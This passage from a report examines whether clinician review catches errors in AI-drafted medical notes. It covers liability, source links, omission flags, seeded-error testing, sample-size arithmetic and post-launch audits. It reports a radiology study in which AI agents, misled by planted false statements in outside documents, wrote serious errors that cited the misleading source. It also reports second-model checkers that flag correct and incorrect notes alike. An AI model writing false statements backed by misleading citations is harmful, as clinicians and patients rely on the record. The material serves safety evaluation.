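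This supports holding the signer responsible, but the participants knew that they would soon have to justify what they did. A doctor who signs a wrong note may hear about it years later or never, so the threat of a lawsuit is a much weaker incentive. Accountability also can't give a doctor missing time or information, such as what a patient said in a language the doctor doesn't speak.

Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no association between liability risk and the quality of care. The studies mainly compared more legal pressure with less, so they don't show what would happen if doctors faced none. They also did not examine how doctors check software-generated drafts.

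Fear of liability may also change what doctors edit without making the notes more accurate. For example, a doctor with one minute to review a note can spend it making a diagnosis sound more cautious and leave a wrong dose uncorrected. In the earlier interviews about edits to scribe drafts, more clinicians mentioned coding and legal requirements than protecting the accuracy of the record.

Makers respond to incentives too, and they control the number of errors that reach the reviewer. In the earlier example, clinicians who catch 60% of the 300 harmful errors let 120 through. Halving that number requires clinicians to catch 80%, or the maker to halve the errors in the drafts while detection stays the same. If only clinicians answer for the errors they miss, the maker has less reason to reduce errors in the drafts.

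Putting all the liability on the developer could have the opposite problem. Suppose it halved the errors to 150, but doctors who no longer feared a claim read less carefully and caught only 30%. Then 105 errors would pass review, barely fewer than before. Nobody knows whether doctors would react that strongly, since they also care about their patients and professional standing. But the example is a reason to hold doctors responsible for errors they could reasonably have caught, and developers responsible for how often their software produces such errors.

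## How can review be strengthened, and how could a manufacturer prove that it works?

Besides telling clinicians to be careful, manufacturers can make errors easier to see, prompt clinicians to look for them, or use software to remove some of them before anyone opens the draft. The evidence for these remedies is uneven. Researchers have often measured whether clinicians like a feature without measuring whether it helps them catch more errors.

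### Links from each statement to its source

When a record summary links to its sources, a clinician who doubts a diagnosis can click on it and read the original entry instead of scrolling through years of notes. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) tried this with 46 medical students, residents and attending physicians, who scored the interface at 86 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. The researchers planted no errors, so the study can't show whether the links helped anyone catch one. Two of the three researchers also work for the vendor.

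The software linked sentences in the summary to the most similar sentences in the source note. But a similar sentence may not support the claim. "Has diabetes" and "mother has diabetes" are close in wording, and a reviewer who sees a link but doesn't open it could approve a false diagnosis.

Citations to medical literature have the same weakness. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), researchers told language models to cite a paper for every clinical claim. Claude Opus 4.6 cited 577 different papers, of which only 15.3% were clinically relevant. A clinician who spot-checked a reference would find a real paper and might not notice that it was about another disease. Systems that retrieve documents before answering should do better, but the CORA study found that real passages could mislead physicians too.

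*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests a stricter form of citation, in which the model must quote its source word for word. Ordinary software can then check that the quotation appears in the source. Deciding whether the quotation supports the claim still requires judgement, and the study used another language model for this.

Links may not save much time either. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* found that verifiable summaries did not significantly reduce the time physicians took to answer questions about patients' records, although 87.5% expected the summaries to make them faster. Links also do not help with omissions.

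### Flags on doubtful or missing passages

Software can flag passages for the clinician to check. *CARE* describes a system that marks summary sentences the source doesn't seem to support, and source sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary. Its designers used documents with known errors to set the thresholds for marking sentences, so that on average no more than 15% of omissions should go unmarked. This guarantee holds only if new documents resemble the ones they used.

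The three clinicians who found 50.4% of omissions without help did about half of their 75 reviews with software that flagged omissions. In those reviews, the clinician or the software marked 79.0% of omissions, and the reviews took no longer than those without flags. But the 79.0% includes omissions that the software flagged and the clinician ignored. The clinicians themselves marked only 60.3%, and the increase from 50.4% could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

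The flags showed clinicians more omissions, but there is no good evidence that fewer remained in the finished summaries. An automated check found that editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without flags, and clinicians edited flagged and unflagged fabrications at similar rates.

Flags also become less useful as records get longer. To meet its target on the three sets of longer documents, the software had to mark between 62% and 72% of the source sentences. A clinician would still have to read about two thirds of the record, which may save too little effort to justify skipping the rest.

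### Judging first, confirming doses and training

A clinician who records a judgement before seeing the software's answer can compare the two. The trials of diagnostic advice give this practice some support, but they don't settle whether it protects patients from wrong advice. It also adds a step to every decision.

For a scribe, the equivalent would be for the doctor to jot down the diagnosis, drug changes and follow-up before opening the draft, then tick off each item against it. This should help most with catching omissions. AI models spot omissions better when they list the facts first, as described below, but it is only a guess that doctors would too.

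Requiring doctors to confirm a few dangerous details focuses their attention on those details. In their census of three scribes, Fox and colleagues found that missing or wrong information about allergies and medication was the largest group of failures, so these fields are sensible choices. Making the doctor type in the dose should be safer than offering a button they can click by reflex, and an empty allergy field would make an omission visible. Better still, software could compare the dose in the note with the prescription and interrupt the doctor only when the two differ.

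A confirmation step can catch errors only in the fields it covers. Suppose 30% of harmful errors concern drugs or allergies, and a confirmation step raises the detection rate for these from 30% to 90%. If doctors still detect only 30% of the other errors, the overall detection rate rises to just 48%. Detection of the other errors could even fall if doctors came to think that confirming the doses was the whole review.

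Training is easy to deliver, but planted errors still lowered the scores of the Pakistani physicians who had completed 20 hours of it. Training also can't give a doctor more time or a better memory of the visit. Practice with feedback may be more useful than a course, and one way to provide it is to seed errors in routine work.

### Seeded errors in routine work

Airports already use this method. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then immediately shows the screener whether they caught it. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this shows screeners threats more often, gives them feedback they would otherwise seldom get, and measures their performance.

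Seeded threats measure screeners' detection reasonably well. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million seeded threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more of the seeded threats were more likely to catch real prohibited items that auditors tried to smuggle through. But they caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the seeded ones, so a screener who catches 90% of seeded threats probably doesn't catch 90% of real ones.

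Each screener had to face about 100 seeded threats before strong performers could be distinguished from weak ones with acceptable reliability, and more once average scores approached 90%. A doctor who signs 20 notes a day, with a seeded error in one of every 50 notes, would need 250 working days to reach 100 seeded errors. A clinic could therefore measure its doctors' performance as a group long before it could fairly judge any individual doctor.

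Seeding can also improve detection, within limits. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a rare letter T among Ls. Students missed fewer Ts when the search included extra trials with a T and feedback on those trials, even when counting only the Ts outside the extra trials. In a second experiment, students looked for both T and O, and those who got extra trials with only one of the letters improved at finding that letter but not the other.

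If the same is true of clinical notes, seeding only wrong doses would teach doctors to look for wrong doses. The seeded errors would also have to include omissions, false examinations and reversed test results, in roughly the forms the software produces.

Seeding errors in real patients' notes also creates a new hazard. The software would have to restore the correct text as soon as the clinician signed, because any failure would leave an error, such as a false dose, in the patient's record. A manufacturer could avoid this by using practice notes, but clinicians might recognise them and read them more carefully than real ones.

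### Checks by rules or a second model

Automatic checks can stop an error before the clinician has to notice it. Fixed rules could block simple mistakes, and a second language model could look for subtler ones.

Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues tested both kinds of check in October 2026 in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*. Six AI agents, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, completed documentation tasks, such as preparing a case for a cancer meeting, in a simulated radiology system. The tasks had 91 versions, and in nearly half of them an outside document contained a plausible false statement, such as the wrong side of the body in a transfer letter. Each agent attempted every version under three sets of safeguards.

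| Safeguards | Attempts with a serious error | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic permissions only | 19.4% | – |
| With 11 fixed rules added | 16.7% | 2.8 points lower (6.1 lower to 0.5 higher) |
| With the rules and a second model | 13.2% | 6.2 points lower (9.5 to 3.0 lower) |

In one case, a scan had shown a blood clot in a patient's lungs, but nobody had yet told the treating team. The agent's draft included a finding from an earlier X-ray that was marked as already communicated, which could have led readers to think the team knew about the scan. A rule blocked the draft because the X-ray report belonged to a different examination. The agent removed the line and asked for someone to tell the team about the clot.

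Together, the two kinds of check removed about a third of the serious errors, reducing the risk by a factor of about 1.5. This is worthwhile, but far from the tenfold reduction that would be certain to move a hazard down a band. About two thirds of the actions the checks blocked would have been fine. In 41 of the 170 attempts where they rightly blocked something, a serious error still got through. Using a larger model as the checker, tested with two of the agents, brought no further improvement.

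The remaining errors would also be difficult for a human reviewer to catch. The agents had usually opened the misleading document, and 58% of the serious false statements they wrote in these cases cited it as the source. A clinician who followed the citation would find the false statement there, which would appear to confirm the draft. No clinicians reviewed the agents' work in the study, so it doesn't show how many of these errors they would have caught.

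A second model may also be poor at judging whether a note contains an error. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, gave 15 openly available models pairs of notes that differed by one sentence, which was wrong in one note and right in the other. The models saw each note separately. Random guessing would judge both notes correctly in about 25% of pairs. Thirteen of the 15 models did worse, and the best scored 28.0%.

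Many of the models classified both notes in a pair the same way. One small model, Gemma 3-4B, flagged 94% of the notes with errors but also about 93% of the correct notes. Models often identified the sentence containing the error but also flagged the correct version of that sentence. A manufacturer that reported only the share of errors its checker flagged would hide this problem.

These were mostly small models, with at most 70 billion parameters, and they had to judge each note without a transcript. GPT-5 mini, a commercial model from 2025, got both notes right in 42.3% of pairs on the one test set it was run on. Current models would probably do better, but a manufacturer should still test its checker on matching pairs of correct and incorrect notes.

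Models are not good at finding facts that a note omits, even when they have the transcript. Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appeared in the note.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the ordinary scored set-ups | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Listing facts, then checking each one in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
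| Listing and checking facts in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best of these methods missed nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions. The thresholds also had to be reset for notes from real products.

The results are better for statements that appear in the draft. HLTH (2026) reports that VeriFact, a system that checks AI-drafted text against the patient's record, agreed with clinicians' judgements 93.2% of the time, while the best agreement among clinicians was 88.5%. But VeriFact can't detect omissions, and it treats the record as true even where the record is wrong.

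If an automatic filter removes the obvious fabrications, the clinician may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors than of the errors in the original drafts. A manufacturer therefore has to test the filter and the clinician together, rather than measure them separately and multiply the results.

### Software that acts alone

For some narrow tasks, it may be better not to have a clinician review each output. Hardian Health says that its client Oxipit has Class IIb certification for its normal chest X-ray software, and that people audit only a sample of the software's outputs. Hardian also gives Skin Analytics as an example of a company whose output clinicians can rely on directly. But it gives no error rates for either company's product, and it advises companies that want to make such claims.

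This approach is attractive because the manufacturer can test the product's safety without having to predict how carefully a tired radiologist will read each report. The safety of such an X-ray product depends on how often it labels an abnormal X-ray as normal, which the manufacturer can measure on stored images with known diagnoses. The software can also leave any uncertain image for a radiologist.

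The manufacturer would need to check about 3,000 X-rays that the software had cleared, and find no mistakes, before it could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 are wrong. If the software then cleared 50,000 X-rays a year with an error rate of one in 1,000, it would make 50 mistakes a year. An audit of 5% of the cleared X-rays would find two or three of them, and the rest would go unnoticed unless the patients came back.

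This wouldn't work for most generative software today. "Normal" is a single answer that a radiologist can later mark right or wrong, while a consultation note contains dozens of statements and may leave out others. An AI scribe also can't send difficult cases to somebody else, though it could perhaps decline to draft a note when the recording is poor.

### A test of the claim

If a clinician reviews every output, the manufacturer should measure how many errors that review catches. It could do this with a seeded-error study of the finished product, including any links, flags and filters. For an ambient scribe, the study might run as follows.

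The manufacturer first decides what counts as an error. According to *Regulating the drafting fiction*, official guidance on scribes consistently requires clinicians to verify the notes but varies on which errors they should catch. The manufacturer therefore needs its own written list of errors, with a severity grade for each, and a written rubric for assigning the grades. Fox and colleagues found little agreement between two AI models that graded the same details without a rubric. With a rubric, two clinicians matched the reference grades exactly in 25 of 32 cases and were within one grade in the rest.

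The participants should be the people who will use the product, including juniors, part-time staff and clinicians who are unenthusiastic about AI. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), senior clinicians checked the underlying data much more thoroughly than juniors did. Only three of the 12 clinicians in that comparison were juniors, but the finding is still a reason not to recruit only senior volunteers.

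Each clinician should hold the consultations themselves, because they will check the draft mainly against their memory. Trained actors should play the patients, so that no seeded error can reach a real patient. The clinicians should have a full clinic's worth of patients, with the usual interruptions and delay before signing. The researchers can tell them that the study concerns the safety of the software without saying how many errors to expect.

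The seeded errors should be rare and should resemble errors that the product has actually made. Seeding omissions takes particular care, because an omission that leaves an awkward gap would be too easy to catch. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove a fact completely from a note, 44% of their attempts failed, mostly because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally.

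An error counts as caught only if the signed note is right. The researchers also need to count correct statements that clinicians changed to wrong ones.

The manufacturer sets the pass mark before the study, based on the risk reduction assumed in the risk file. If review is assumed to cut the risk to a tenth, the study has to support a detection rate of 90%. The mark should apply to severe errors separately, since good results on minor errors could otherwise offset missed overdoses.

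A similar study could test a remedy by randomly assigning clinicians to use the software with or without it. Chanda and colleagues suggest such an experiment for citations. It would pair correct and incorrect recommendations with evidence that supports them, evidence that only matches the topic, evidence that contradicts them, or no evidence. This would show whether sources help clinicians notice errors or just make the software more persuasive.

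### How many errors the test needs

Suppose that clinicians catch exactly 90% of errors and that each catch is independent of the others. The chance that they catch all of *n* seeded errors is 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times. For 28 errors it is 5.2%, and for 29 it is 4.7%. If they catch all 29, the manufacturer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 90%. For a detection rate *r*, the general condition is:

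*r*ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For a 99% detection rate, the manufacturer needs to seed at least 299 errors, and reviewers need to catch all of them. The manufacturer can allow some misses if it sets the number in advance and seeds more errors.

| Misses allowed | Errors needed to support a rate above 90% | Errors needed to support a rate above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

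The smallest test, which requires clinicians to catch all 29 errors, is cheap to run but risky for the manufacturer. If clinicians' true catch rate is 95%, they have only a 23% chance of catching all 29, so a product that should pass would usually fail. With 179 errors and 11 misses allowed, the same product would pass about 81% of the time, and a product with a true catch rate of 90% or less would still have at most a 5% chance of passing.

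These numbers assume that the errors are independent, which they are not if one clinician reviews several of them. Some clinicians are more careful than others, and a careful one is likely to catch them all. In the extreme case, a manufacturer could show all the errors to one very careful doctor and learn nothing about how other doctors would perform.

Suppose that four in five clinicians catch 98% of errors and one in five catches only 55%. The average is 89.4%, so the product should fail a test of whether the rate is above 90%. If the product passes when clinicians catch all 30 errors in the test, its chance of passing wrongly depends on how many clinicians share those errors.

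| Clinicians | Errors each | Chance of passing with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 3% |
| 15 | 2 | 6% |
| 5 | 6 | 19% |
| 1 | 30 | 44% |

A common correction for this is to multiply the number of errors by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of errors per clinician and ρ measures how alike one clinician's results are. With ten errors each and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the 29 errors become 56 and the 299 become 569. The correction is approximate for such small numbers of misses, but it shows why recruiting more clinicians is better than giving each one more errors.

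Reusing the same error causes a similar problem. If 30 clinicians see the same wrong paracetamol dose, the study measures how visible that dose is. Eminovic and colleagues handled this by treating all attempts at the same case as one cluster, and a manufacturer should treat repeated errors the same way.

Keeping the seeded errors rare makes the study larger. If one note in 50 contains an error, 15 clinicians who each review 100 notes, or about five clinic days' worth, will see 30 errors in total. Fifteen is the smallest group the FDA recommends for human factors validation. Supporting a claim that clinicians catch 99% of errors would take about 150 clinicians and 15,000 notes, before any correction for the same clinician reviewing several errors. Few manufacturers could afford that, so a claim that review removes 99% of the risk will usually be untested.

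The manufacturer should also report every test it runs. If the true rate is 90%, a single test with 29 errors has about a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of ten separate tests passes is 38%. A company that ran ten and published only the one that passed would be reporting a chance result.

### What to monitor after launch

The detection rate from the study may not last. Clinicians become used to the product, clinics get busier, and an update to the model may produce different errors. After launch, the manufacturer needs to know how many errors the drafts contain and how many remain in the signed notes.

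A manufacturer can test review directly by comparing the recording, the draft and the signed note for a random sample of visits. Suppose auditors find 30 harmful errors in the drafts from 1,000 visits, and clinicians corrected 18 of them. The detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 75%. The audit has to happen before the vendor deletes the recordings. It will probably overstate detection a little, because it doesn't count errors that both the clinician and the auditor missed.

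Counting edits is cheaper but can point the wrong way. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot of AI-drafted summaries covering 100 hospital admissions. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of summaries that physicians had written, but the attending physicians who reviewed them found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. A dashboard of edits would have made the AI drafts look better. (The hospital system has since linked every fact in the summaries to the original note.)

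Complaints are worth investigating, but counting them is a poor way to estimate how many errors get past review. Patients can complain only about errors they see and recognise. Clinicians may not trace a wrong entry back to the software, and some errors cause no trouble for years.

Errors that escape review can also spread before anyone finds them. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) studies what happens when a note contains a diagnosis that the record doesn't support and another model later summarises that record. The summary may drop the diagnosis, mention it as a possibility or state it as confirmed. Auditors should therefore trace these errors into later summaries and letters, where the next clinician may have no reason to doubt them.

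Automatic evaluation can cover far more cases than human auditors can. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (Giese, 2026) describes how Limbic, which makes an AI therapy agent, used a language model to score 19,674 real conversations. The company compared the model's scores with clinicians' ratings from an earlier trial, and clinicians also scored 128 of the transcripts independently. Giese expects this kind of automatic scoring to become common because nobody could read so many conversations.

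That approach suits a general quality score better than a count of missed facts. If 20 of 1,000 signed notes have a harmful omission, a checker as good as Fox and colleagues' step-by-step method would flag about five of them, along with 26 complete notes. Auditors could find those five by reading 31 notes instead of 1,000, which would help them learn what goes wrong. But they would miss the other 15 if they read only the flagged notes, so the manufacturer still needs the random sample to estimate the rate of harmful omissions.

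The manufacturer should also break down the results by severity, specialty and type of visit. The detection rate could average 90% even if doctors at one clinic sign without reading, or can't detect the errors at all in interpreted visits. The manufacturer should repeat the seeded-error study after any major change to the model or the review screen, and decide in advance what it will do if the detection rate falls. If it assumed 90% in the risk file but measures 60% in the audit, four times as many errors are escaping as it estimated. It then has to correct the estimate and add other controls if the remaining risk is too high.
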